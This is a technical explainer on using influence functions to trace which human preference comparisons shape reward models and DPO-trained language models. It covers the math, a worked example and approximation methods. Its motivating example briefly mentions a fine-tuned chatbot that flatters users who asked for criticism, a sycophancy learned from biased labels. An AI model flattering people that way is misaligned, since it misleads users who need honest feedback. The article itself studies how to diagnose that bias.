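# Influence function estimates for reward models and direct preference optimization

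## What does an influence function measure, and what is a model trained on comparisons?

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. It comes from 1970s statistics, where people used it to find the data points that most affected a fitted result. Machine-learning researchers later applied it to neural networks and, since 2024, to models that learn from human comparisons of two responses.

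In a typical use of influence functions, a developer fine-tunes a chatbot on 100,000 human comparisons, finds that it gives needlessly long answers or flatters people who asked for criticism, and wants to know which comparisons taught it to do so. The cause may be bias among the people who labeled the data. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two such biases. Length bias is labelers' tendency to prefer longer responses because they seem more informative, regardless of the content. Sycophancy bias is the tendency to favor responses that agree with the user or flatter them, even when those responses are inaccurate or unhelpful. If the developer read all 100,000 comparisons, they would find plenty in which the labeler chose a long response, but many of those responses were probably just better, and reading alone cannot show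 which comparisons changed the model.

### Comparisons and reward models

A comparison, or preference pair, is a prompt $x$ with two responses. A labeler has marked one, $y_w$, as chosen and the other, $y_l$, as rejected. The labeler usually records no reason, so a choice made for accuracy looks the same in the data as one made for length.

A reward model turns such choices into numbers. Developers usually build one from a language model by adding a layer that outputs a single score $r_\theta(x,y)$ for a response, where $\theta$ stands for the model's trainable parameters. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability that people prefer one response to another depend only on the difference between the two scores. Training minimizes minus the log of the probability that the model assigns to the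 labeler's actual choice:

$$\ell_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. At a margin of zero the loss is 0.69, at a margin of 2 it is 0.13, and at a margin of −2 (the rejected response scores higher) it is 2.13. The loss depends only on the margin, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it. A larger margin lowers the loss whatever the reason for it, so if chosen responses tend to be longer, a reward model can lower its loss by adding a little to the score for every extra sentence.

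In the usual pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. An influence score for a reward model therefore doesn't directly measure a training example's effect on the chatbot that users meet, which is trained in this later stage.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. They began with the objective of the reinforcement learning stage, which is to maximize the expected reward minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the language model has drifted from a frozen reference model. That problem has a known solution. The best language model multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then rescales so that the probabilities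 add up to one. Solving this for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the reference model's probability, and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, since it is a sum over all possible responses. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the DPO loss:

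$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with a margin computed from the language model's own probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues call the quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ the implicit reward. The reference model is normally the model that DPO starts from, which has already been fine-tuned on example responses. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the original objective penalizes drift from the reference model, and in the loss it multiplies changes in log-probability to give the margin. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. The margin is then $0.1 \times \log 4$, or about 0.14, and the loss has fallen only from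 0.69 to 0.63.

### Leave-one-out retraining

Leave-one-out retraining measures the effect of one comparison directly, by removing it, training the model again from the same starting point, and seeing what changed. The quantity whose change is measured is called the query. It is usually the loss on a small validation set chosen to express a trait. For length bias, Min and colleagues collected 2,629 held-out comparisons in which the chosen response was the shorter one. A reward model that favors length does badly on that set. If removing a training comparison lowers the loss there, the comparison was pushing the model toward length.

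Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* that the method takes $n+1$ training runs for $n$ comparisons. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an openly published training recipe, reports that one DPO run for a model with 8 billion parameters takes ten hours on eight H100 processors, or 80 GPU-hours. At that rate, 100,000 runs would take eight million GPU-hours, which is more than 900 years on a single processor. For the 70-billion-parameter model, which takes 19 hours on 64 processors, the same number of runs would take about 122 million GPU-hours. The total is large even for a smaller dataset. The 8-billion-parameter run in *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) used 11,594 training comparisons and only 14 GPU-hours, but leaving out each comparison in turn would take about 162,000 GPU-hours. Selective checks also require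 a lot of compute. For *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, researchers spent about 5,700 GPU-hours validating influence scores by retraining.

Leave-one-out retraining is also sensitive to randomness in training, such as the order of the data. The effect of one comparison among 100,000 may be smaller than the difference between two runs on identical data. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists this sensitivity among the reasons researchers increasingly question leave-one-out as a target, along with its tendency to miss the effects of groups of examples. If a thousand comparisons all teach the same preference for length, removing any one of them may change almost nothing.

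### Deriving the influence function

The influence function replaces all those retrainings with a derivative. The derivation below follows Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Write $\ell(z,\theta)$ for the loss on a training example $z$, which can be a comparison with either of the two losses above. Assume that training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average loss over all $n$ examples. Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$:

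$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)$$

Setting $\epsilon = 1/n$ amounts to adding a second copy of $z$, and $\epsilon = -1/n$ deletes it. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every small $\epsilon$

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla_\theta \ell(z_i,\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

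Since this holds for every small $\epsilon$, its derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ is zero too. By the chain rule, the first term contributes the Hessian $H$ (the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss) times the rate at which the parameters move. The second contributes the gradient of $z$, plus a piece that vanishes at $\epsilon = 0$. Hence

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla_\theta \ell(z,\hat\theta) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

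That is the influence of $z$ on the parameters. For its influence on a query $f(\theta)$, such as a validation loss, take the dot product with the query's gradient:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

The predicted effect of deleting $z$ on the query loss is $-\mathcal{I}(z)/n$. For a comparison with a score of 50 in a training set of 100,000 comparisons, this is a decrease of 0.0005.

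The average of the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 is an example small enough to check by hand. The average, 4, is the value of $\theta$ that minimizes the loss $\tfrac12(\theta - z_i)^2$ over the five numbers, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient for the number 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$, so its influence on $\theta$ is +6, and the formula predicts that deleting it changes the average by $-6/5$, or −1.2. The true change is −1.5, from 4 to 2.5. The prediction is off because deleting one number out of five is not a small change in weight. With 100,000 numbers, the relative error would be one part in 100,000.

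In $\mathcal{I}(z)$, the training gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell(z,\hat\theta)$ is the direction in which the loss on $z$ rises fastest. Extra weight on $z$ moves the parameters the opposite way, which is why the formula has a minus sign. The query gradient $\nabla_\theta f(\hat\theta)$ is the direction in which the query loss rises fastest. If the two gradients point the same way, extra weight on $z$ tends to lower the query loss as well.

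The inverse Hessian corrects for the rest of the data. Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the "resistance" of the other training examples. The correction is easiest to see along the Hessian's own axes, the directions in which its curvatures $h_k$ act separately. If $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the components of the query gradient and the training gradient along axis $k$, the score is

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\sum_k \frac{a_k\,b_k}{h_k}$$

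In a direction with curvature 1, the other examples' losses climb quickly as the parameters move, so $z$ can shift the parameters only a little. The same gradient components count a hundred times as much in a direction with curvature 0.01. Leaving out curvature can give wrong estimates. When Koh and Liang did so for a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful, although many were harmful.

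One can save most of the work by first computing $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta f(\hat\theta)$ once for a query and then taking its dot product with the gradient of each training example. This requires no retraining. Using an approximation to the inverse Hessian, Min and colleagues took 11.1 hours to compute and compress the gradients of 100,000 comparisons, and 92.3 seconds to turn them into scores.

The derivation assumes a smooth loss with a single minimum and a training run that reached it, and language models satisfy neither condition. The *CantoneseLLM v2* run, for instance, stopped after one pass through its comparisons. The Bradley-Terry loss also keeps falling as margins grow, so it has no minimum for a model flexible enough to rank every comparison correctly. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, defend the method for reward models and DPO on the ground that the losses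 are convex. The losses are convex in the margin, but the derivation needs them to be convex in the neural network's parameters, and they are not.

The standard fix is damping, which adds a small positive constant $\lambda$ to every curvature $h_k$. This prevents division by zero in directions where the training loss is flat, but it also changes what the score estimates. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) combine damping with a version of the Hessian that has no negative curvatures. They interpret the result as where the parameters would move if $z$ gained weight while a penalty kept both the parameters and the model's outputs on the training data near their present values. This more local effect is reasonable to study in a fine-tuned model, but it differs from the leave-one-out effect.

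### Which sign means harmful

Because the formula has a minus sign, a positive score means that giving a comparison more weight raises the query loss. For the validation set in which the chosen responses are short, a comparison with a positive score pushes the reward model toward favoring longer responses. All scores below follow this convention, even where the original paper does not.

Papers use different sign conventions, so a positive score can mark a harmful comparison in one paper and a helpful one in another. Koh and Liang and Min and colleagues both use the formula above, and Min and colleagues call a comparison with a positive score "negatively-contributing" because it harms the reward model. Zhang and colleagues drop the minus sign, so their high scores mark helpful comparisons. Sindlinger and colleagues also drop it, because they estimate the effect of removing an example. *Explaining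 Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) defines its score as minus the derivative of the loss, which is equivalent to dropping the minus sign. Li and colleagues compute the score with the minus sign, then negate it, rescale it to lie between −1 and 1, and report it as a "contribution".

### From robust statistics to preference data

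Frank Hampel's 1974 work on influence belongs to robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad data points cannot spoil. Around the same time, R. Dennis Cook and others developed related diagnostics for linear regression on small datasets; one example from 1980 had 24 data points and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang brought the idea to deep learning in 2017 by showing how to apply the inverse Hessian without forming the matrix explicitly. One use they demonstrated was finding mislabeled emails in a spam dataset, which is similar to finding bad comparisons. Scaling remained difficult, and before 2023 the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues then applied them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, but studied only pretrained models and named fine-tuning on human preferences as future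 work.

In 2024, Li and colleagues substituted the reward-model loss and the DPO loss into the influence function formula for a dataset of about 100,000 comparisons. In 2025, Min and colleagues used influence scores to look for biased labels. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) reported promising results on a single small dataset from using the scores to filter noisy comparisons out of reward-model training. Zhang and colleagues used them the same year to choose training data for DPO.

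## How does the formula change when each training example is a comparison?

The influence formula uses the gradient of the training loss for each example and the Hessian of that loss. When each example is a comparison, both depend on the margin between the two responses, and this dependence affects what an influence score can mean.

### The gradient of one comparison

Write $m$ for the margin and $p = \sigma(m)$ for the probability that the model gives to the labeler's actual choice. The Bradley-Terry loss is then $-\log p$. The derivative of the sigmoid is $p(1-p)$, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is $-p(1-p)/p$, or $-(1-p)$. The chain rule gives

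$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -(1-p)\,g, \qquad g = \nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_w) - \nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

The vector $g$ is the gradient difference, the direction in which the chosen response's score increases fastest relative to the rejected one's. The quantity $1-p$ is the probability the model gives to the opposite choice from the labeler's, so it measures how wrong the model is about this comparison. In DPO, the margin comes from the implicit reward, and Zhang and colleagues write $g$ as $\beta$ times the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities.

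The query usually consists of comparisons too, so its gradient has the same form. For a training comparison $z$ and a single validation comparison $v$, the score is

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -(1-p_v)(1-p_z)\; g_v^\top H^{-1} g_z$$

The influence on a validation set is the average of this quantity over every comparison $v$ in the set. The factor $1-p_v$ gives little weight to comparisons that the model already gets right with confidence. If the chosen response is always the shorter one, the comparisons where the model most strongly prefers the longer response get the most weight.

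### What the two responses share

Whatever the two responses have in common cancels out of $g$. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) derives this for the usual kind of reward model, where the score is $w^\top h + b$. Here $h$ is the language model's final-layer representation of the prompt and response, and $w$ and $b$ are the added scoring layer's parameters. The gradient with respect to $w$ is $-(1-p)(h_w - h_l)$, so only the difference between the two representations matters. The gradient with respect to $b$ is zero, because $b$ adds the same amount to both scores.

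Adding a constant to all rewards therefore doesn't change the loss. The loss has zero curvature in that direction, so its Hessian has no inverse. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) solves this by leaving the constant out of the model, and damping also works. With either fix, the comparisons still provide information only about the difference between two rewards, not their overall level. A query about a margin makes sense for a reward model, but the answer to a query about a single response's reward depends partly on how the developer fixed the constant.

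Cancellation also makes the gradient small when two responses are nearly identical, even if the difference between them is important. Xie and colleagues found that, among comparisons with nearly the same value of $1-p$, the gradient still grew with the distance between the two responses' representations. On RewardBench, a test set for reward models, the reasoning comparisons had the smallest gradients on average. Their two responses may differ by only one wrong step in a piece of code, whereas a safety comparison may pair a refusal with full compliance. When Xie and colleagues rescaled the loss to offset this distance, reward models improved by more than 5% on the reasoning category in some settings. Ranking comparisons by gradient size will therefore tend to favor those whose responses look very different.

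### Confident fits and flipped labels

The table gives the two weights for a comparison at several margins. The first multiplies the comparison's gradient difference in the loss gradient, and the second multiplies its contribution to the Hessian, which this section covers later.

| Margin | Gradient weight, $1-p$ | Curvature weight, $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
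| 2 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A comparison that the model fits confidently has a small gradient, so giving it extra weight has little effect on the model. Flipping its label swaps the chosen and rejected responses, which reverses the sign of the margin $m$ and turns $p$ into $1-p$. The gradient changes from $-(1-p)\,g$ to $+p\,g$, where $g$, $p$ and $m$ still refer to the original label. The new gradient points the opposite way and is $p/(1-p) = e^m$ times as long, which is about 7.4 times at a margin of 2 and 148 times at a margin of 5.

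Influence scores are therefore a natural tool for finding mislabeled comparisons. If the model has learned from most of the data that one response is better, a comparison labeled the other way gets a large weight, whether the label is a mistake or a careful labeler noticed something that everyone else missed. Koh and Liang observe that in ordinary logistic regression, examples with high training loss get more influence and outliers can dominate the parameters.

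The formula can also estimate what correcting a label would do. Koh and Liang treat a changed example as one deletion plus one addition. For a flipped comparison, the predicted change in the parameters is

$$-\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\big[\,p\,g + (1-p)\,g\,\big] = -\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}g$$

and $p$ has disappeared. Deleting a comparison that the model fits with 99% confidence should change almost nothing, because its gradient weight is 0.01. Flipping it should have a hundred times the effect. Experiments that flip labels and experiments that delete comparisons therefore measure quite different things.

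Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots, fits one Bradley-Terry score per chatbot without using the text of the responses. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, used influence functions to look for small sets of votes that determine which chatbot ranks first. In a dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two changed the top chatbot from GPT-4-1106-preview to GPT-4-0125-preview. In those two votes, GPT-4-0125-preview had lost to chatbots ranked 22nd and 45th. The Bradley-Terry model had given these outcomes a low probability, so the votes had a gradient weight close to 1. Huang and colleagues confirmed the change by refitting the scores without the two votes. When they instead removed 1% of the votes at random, the top chatbot stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials.

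The two leading chatbots had nearly equal scores, so the ranking was easy to change. The votes also look odd, because when Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to compare the answers, in both cases it favored the one the voter had rejected.

### The Hessian

Differentiating the gradient once more gives the second derivatives of the loss on one comparison:

$$\nabla^2_\theta \ell = p(1-p)\,g\,g^\top \;-\; (1-p)\,\nabla^2_\theta m$$

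The part with $g\,g^\top$ is the Gauss-Newton term. The matrix $g\,g^\top$ is the outer product of the gradient difference with itself, so it has curvature only along $g$. Through this term, each comparison adds curvature only in directions that change its own margin. The Hessian $H$ is the average over all comparisons, so its curvature is high in directions that would change many margins and low in directions that would change few.

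If the reward is linear in the parameters, $\nabla^2_\theta m$ is zero and the Gauss-Newton term is the whole Hessian. Shen and colleagues note that the model is then a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. The weight $p(1-p)$ is largest when the model is undecided and small when it is confident. They compare a confident prediction to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how strong either player is. If the beginner wins, the game reveals more, and the gradient weight is nearly 1. The Gauss-Newton term is the same whichever response the labeler chose, since swapping the responses changes neither $p(1-p)$ nor $g\,g^\top$. Shen and colleagues use this to decide which pairs to send to labelers.

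The leftover part, $-(1-p)\,\nabla^2_\theta m$, matters for neural networks because they are not linear in their parameters. This reward-curvature term contains the second derivatives of the chosen response's score minus those of the rejected one's, so it can be indefinite, meaning positive in some directions and negative in others. If it is negative enough to outweigh the Gauss-Newton term in any direction, the Hessian has negative curvature in that direction and the derivation of the influence function no longer holds. The Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the margin, and according to the textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), this guarantees that the Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative curvature. The guarantee does not extend to the full Hessian, so the convexity argument of Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju supports a score that uses the Gauss-Newton matrix, not the original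 formula.

Researchers commonly drop the reward-curvature term. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) drops it when analyzing a loss with the same form as DPO's. The general justification is partly empirical. *A New Perspective on Shampoo's Preconditioner* (2024) cites earlier work in which the Gauss-Newton part closely tracked the full Hessian during neural network training. For comparisons, there is also reason to expect the reward-curvature contributions to cancel. Suppose four people label the same pair of responses, three choose the first, and the model gives that choice a probability of 3/4. The three majority labels each contribute $-\tfrac14\nabla^2_\theta m$, the dissenting label contributes $+\tfrac34\nabla^2_\theta m$, and the total is zero. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so the cancellation has to happen across different pairs and will be less exact. For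 a single comparison that the model gets badly wrong, with a margin of −3, the reward-curvature term has a weight of 0.95 and the Gauss-Newton term has a weight of 0.05.

Large margins also cause difficulty because they shrink the Hessian along with the gradients. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) derives the DPO Hessian and notes that it approaches zero as training separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones. At a margin of 5, both weights in the table are 0.007. If every comparison has a margin near 5, the gradients are tiny, but the inverse Hessian multiplies them by about 150 and restores them to ordinary size. A comparison that the model fits confidently therefore gets a small score only if the model fits similar comparisons less confidently, or if damping is much larger than the remaining curvature.

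### A worked example

Suppose that a reward model has just two parameters and scores a response as $\theta_1 \times \text{quality} + \theta_2 \times \text{length}$, in arbitrary units. The training data contains two pairs of responses:

- In pair A, the first response is one unit better and one unit shorter than the second, so the feature difference is $(1,-1)$.
- In pair B, the first response is one unit worse and three units longer, so the feature difference is $(-1,3)$.

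Four labelers judge each of two pairs, A and B, which makes eight comparisons. On each pair, three of the four choose the first response, which is the better answer in pair A and the longer one in pair B.

The loss is lowest when the model gives the first response a probability of 3/4 in both pairs, which requires a margin of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. Hence $\theta_1 - \theta_2 = \ln 3$ and $-\theta_1 + 3\theta_2 = \ln 3$, and the solution is $\theta = (2\ln 3, \ln 3)$. Both weights are positive, so the reward increases with length as well as quality.

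The query is the loss on one validation comparison in which the chosen response is one unit better and two units shorter, a difference of $(1,-2)$. The margin is $2\ln 3 - 2\ln 3 = 0$, so the model gives each response a probability of $\tfrac12$ of being preferred. The loss is 0.693, and the query gradient is $-\tfrac12(1,-2) = (-0.5, 1)$.

All eight comparisons have $p(1-p) = 3/16$, so the Hessian and its inverse are

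$$H = \frac{3}{32}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -4\\ -4 & 10\end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \frac{32}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 1\\ 1 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $H^{-1}$ by the query gradient gives $(-8/3,\,0)$. The score of each comparison is minus the dot product of this vector with the comparison's own gradient:

| Label | Count | Gradient | Dot product with query gradient | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
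| A, majority | 3 | (−0.25, 0.25) | 0.375 | −0.667 |
| A, dissenting | 1 | (0.75, −0.75) | −1.125 | +2.0 |
| B, majority | 3 | (0.25, −0.75) | −0.875 | +0.667 |
| B, dissenting | 1 | (−0.75, 2.25) | 2.625 | −2.0 |

The labels with positive (harmful) scores are those where the labeler chose the longer, worse response. The dissenting label on pair A scores three times as high as any majority label on pair B because the model's prediction error on it was three times as large. A developer who looked only at the highest score would find that labeler and miss the three on pair B, whose scores add up to the same total.

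The scores sum to zero within each pair because the model matches the labelers' 3-to-1 split exactly, so three scores of size 0.667 cancel one of size 2.0. More generally, training gradients sum to zero at any minimum of the average loss, so the scores for any query sum to zero over the whole dataset. Unless every score is zero, some comparisons will look harmful and others helpful however good the data is, so positive scores alone are not evidence of bias.

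### What the Hessian changes

The dot products in the table ignore the Hessian. They have the right signs (a negative dot product corresponds to a positive score), but they make a majority label on pair B appear 2.3 times as influential as one on pair A. With the Hessian, the two labels' influences are equal in size. The dot product is larger for pair B mainly because its responses differ more in length. Xie and colleagues found the same effect in real reward models.

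The Hessian corrects for this because it accounts for how a change in the weights affects the loss on the other comparisons. A plain gradient step on a majority label from pair B would raise the weight on length and lower the weight on quality. That would shrink the margin on pair A and increase the loss on its labels. The influence function instead predicts that both weights rise equally, which leaves the margin on pair A unchanged. The scores are equal because the query difference $(1,-2)$ is half of pair A's difference minus half of pair B's, and the margins combine in the same way. A label that raises the margin on pair B therefore lowers the query margin by the same amount that an equally surprising label raising the margin on pair A would increase it.

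In this example the Hessian changes the sizes of the scores but not their order, though in other cases it can change the order too. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression on small pictures of clothing, a model simple enough that its Hessian can be computed accurately. They ranked the training examples by inverse-Hessian influence and by the effect of one gradient step, and the two rankings were nearly uncorrelated. They argue that the two methods measure different effects of giving an example extra weight. The gradient-step method assumes a single further training step, while the inverse-Hessian method assumes that the model settles at a new minimum. The second assumption is a closer match for a developer who wants to know what retraining without a comparison would do.

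A model with two parameters is easy to refit exactly, so the predictions can be checked. The formula predicts that removing one majority label from pair B changes the query loss by $-0.667/8$, or −0.083. The true change is −0.096. Part of the error arises because only four labels determine the margin on pair B, and the formula does not account for the curvature lost when one is removed. Huang and colleagues describe a correction that divides the predicted change by one minus the example's leverage, a measure of how much of the fit depends on that example. Here the leverage is 1/4, so the correction moves the predicted change in the query margin from 0.167 to 0.222, compared with a true value of 0.203.

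Flipping the label is a bigger change than deleting it, and the formula predicts its effect less accurately. It gives −0.333, about 40% larger in magnitude than the −0.237 from refitting. The error is even larger for removing the dissenting label on pair A. The formula predicts a modest −0.25, but the remaining labels on that pair all agree, so the refitted margin would grow without limit. Real reward models can have this problem too.

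### A score belongs to the comparison

A high score does not show whether the chosen response is good or whether the labeler had a good reason for choosing it. In the example, the same two responses in pair A produce a score of −0.667 under one label and +2.0 under the other.

Extra weight on a comparison also doesn't always raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's. If one majority label on pair B gets a second copy, the formula predicts that both parameters rise by 1/6. If the chosen response has quality 1 and length 4 and the rejected one has quality 2 and length 1, the chosen response's score rises by 0.83 and the rejected one's by 0.5. The margin between them therefore grows by 0.33 in favor of the chosen response, as the label indicates, even though both scores rise.

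Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, proved that near a minimum with positive curvature in every direction, adding a comparison with a small weight $\epsilon$ changes its own margin by approximately $\epsilon\,(1-p)\,g^\top H^{-1} g$, which is positive as long as $g$ is not zero. No such guarantee exists for the individual responses' scores. The paper gives a sufficient condition for one, but it is so demanding that Bareilles and colleagues consider it highly unlikely to hold for language models. When they ran DPO on six Llama models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, the chosen response's score sometimes fell after a gradient step, and the rejected response's score sometimes rose.

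When a comparison gets a high influence score on a length-bias query, you can't tell from the score alone whether the model learned to rate something in the long response higher or something in the short one lower. Anyone inspecting the comparison has to read both responses.

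## How do EK-FAC, DataInf and gradient similarity approximate the score for comparisons?

The Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters has $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, which would take up 256 exabytes at four bytes each. Fine-tuning with LoRA (low-rank adaptation) makes the Hessian smaller because it trains only small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Min and colleagues used LoRA to train a reward model from Llama-3-8B, with about 42 million trainable parameters. Its Hessian would still take up 7 petabytes, and the computation needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width.

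There are also too few comparisons to make the matrix invertible without damping. Each comparison adds Gauss-Newton curvature only along its own gradient difference $g$, so 100,000 comparisons can produce curvature in at most 100,000 of the 42 million directions. The matrix has zero curvature in the rest.

The conjugate gradient method finds $H^{-1}\nabla f$ by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the Hessian, without forming the Hessian itself. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* uses it for a Bradley-Terry reward model, with a dataset of about 8,500 pairs of short summaries and 100 validation pairs as the query. Each multiplication requires more gradient computations on the training data, and the process must start again for each new query. The methods below instead replace the Hessian with something easy to invert, or leave it out.

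### EK-FAC in general

EK-FAC stands for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. Grosse and colleagues used it for language models, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes its steps for ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

It starts by treating each layer separately, which sets all curvature between weights in different layers to zero. Take one layer with weight matrix $W$, input vector $u$ and output $Wu$. For a single token, the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is $\delta u^\top$, where $\delta$ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. Every entry of this gradient is one number from $\delta$ times one number from $u$. If inputs and output gradients are statistically independent, the layer's curvature splits into two much smaller matrices:

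$$H_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \text{average of } uu^\top, \quad S = \text{average of } \delta\delta^\top$$

The Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of $A$ by the whole matrix $S$. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block has $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries, while $A$ and $S$ together have 34 million.

Next come the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$. Pairing one eigenvector of each gives an axis in the space of the layer's weights, and the plain Kronecker approximation takes the product of the two eigenvalues as the curvature along that axis. That product can be inaccurate. EK-FAC keeps the axes but measures the curvature along them, by projecting the gradients of individual examples onto each axis and averaging the squares. The inverse is then a matter of division. The score is the earlier sum over axes of the query gradient's component times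 the training gradient's, now with measured curvatures $h_k$ and damping $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) \approx -\sum_k \frac{a_k\,b_k}{h_k + \lambda}$$

*Better Hessians Matter* (2025) found that the Kronecker factorization is the main source of EK-FAC's lost accuracy, even after the eigenvalue correction.

According to the project page for *Bergson*, EleutherAI's open-source library for tracing model behavior to training data, EK-FAC takes about as much compute as one training run. A user computes the query gradient, divides it by the curvatures once, and then takes its dot product with each training gradient during a single pass through the data, so the training gradients don't need to be stored.

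### EK-FAC for comparisons

No published study appears to have used EK-FAC with a Bradley-Terry or DPO loss. *Kronfluence*, a research library for EK-FAC, supports linear and convolutional layers and has the user define the training task, so a comparison loss should be possible. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) say that *Bergson* can handle models up to Llama-3-8B. Its documented loss settings are cross-entropy, a divergence between distributions, and a reinforcement learning loss for responses with rewards. The details of EK-FAC for comparisons therefore have to be derived, and nobody seems to have tested them.

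The curvature EK-FAC estimates is normally the Fisher matrix, the average outer product of loss gradients when the labels come from the model's own predictions. The instructions for *simple influence* (2023), a PyTorch library, accordingly tell users to sample targets from the model's output. For a comparison, the target to sample is which response wins. With probability $p$ the sampled label agrees with the labeler's and the gradient is $-(1-p)g$. With probability $1-p$ it disagrees and the gradient is $+p\,g$. The average outer product is

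$$p\,(1-p)^2\,gg^\top + (1-p)\,p^2\,gg^\top = p(1-p)\,gg^\top$$

which is exactly the Gauss-Newton term of the comparison loss.

Someone adapting language-model code to DPO might sample the next token instead, which gives the Fisher matrix of a different loss. That matrix has high curvature in any direction that changes token probabilities, including directions that raise the log-probabilities of both responses equally and leave the margin unchanged. Such a change doesn't increase the loss on the other comparisons, so the scores would be too small in those directions. This mistake can't happen with a reward model because it outputs only a score for each response.

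Sampling labels isn't strictly necessary either. The Bradley-Terry loss is binary cross-entropy with the margin as the model's output and a target of 1. curvlinops' *Internals*, the developer notes for another curvature library, lists binary cross-entropy among the losses whose second derivative the library can factor into a square root. Here that root is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and multiplying the gradient of the margin by it gives the right curvature.

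A harder question is how to combine the tokens. A layer processes many tokens in each response, and the gradient of the margin with respect to its weights is

$$G = \sum_{t \in \text{chosen}} \delta_t u_t^\top \;-\; \sum_{t \in \text{rejected}} \delta_t u_t^\top$$

where each sum includes the prompt's tokens as well as the response's, and $\delta_t$ is the gradient of that response's score (or $\beta$ times its log-probability) with respect to the layer's output at token $t$. The usual way to build $A$ and $S$ averages over tokens as if they were separate examples. Squaring removes the minus sign, so material that the two responses share adds to $S$ twice when it ought to cancel. $A$ and $S$ may then give the layer axes that suit the individual responses better than the differences between them.

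The eigenvalue correction can correct some of the error, but only if the software treats the comparison as one example. Suppose that along some axis, the chosen response's gradient has a component of 10 and the rejected response's has a component of 9. The margin gradient's component is the difference, 1, and its square is also 1. If the software treats each response as a separate example, it adds the squares and gets 100 + 81 = 181. This mistake would be easy to make, because DPO code often puts chosen and rejected responses into one batch as separate sequences, and Bergson collects gradients per sequence or per token.

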